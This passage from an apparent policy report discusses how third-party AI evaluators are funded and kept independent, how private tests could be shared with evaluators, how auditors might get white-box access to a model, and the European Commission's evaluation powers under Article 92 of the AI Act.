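Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer money from a shared pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic also says that evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the companies they evaluate. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes wider doubts about the field's independence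 and the state of its science. There are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their private test questions. Companies keep some of their tests private too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand these tests to third parties, who would run them and publish only the results. It cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part even though testing is voluntary.

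Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, which would let outside auditors analyse a model's circuits without being able to copy its weights. The auditors' findings might still reveal how the company built the model, so they and the company would also have to agree on what the auditors could publish.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement, either to check compliance with the law when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The wording on access seems broad enough to include activations, which would let the Commission demand the access that circuit analysis requires,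 though it would also need people who can do the analysis.
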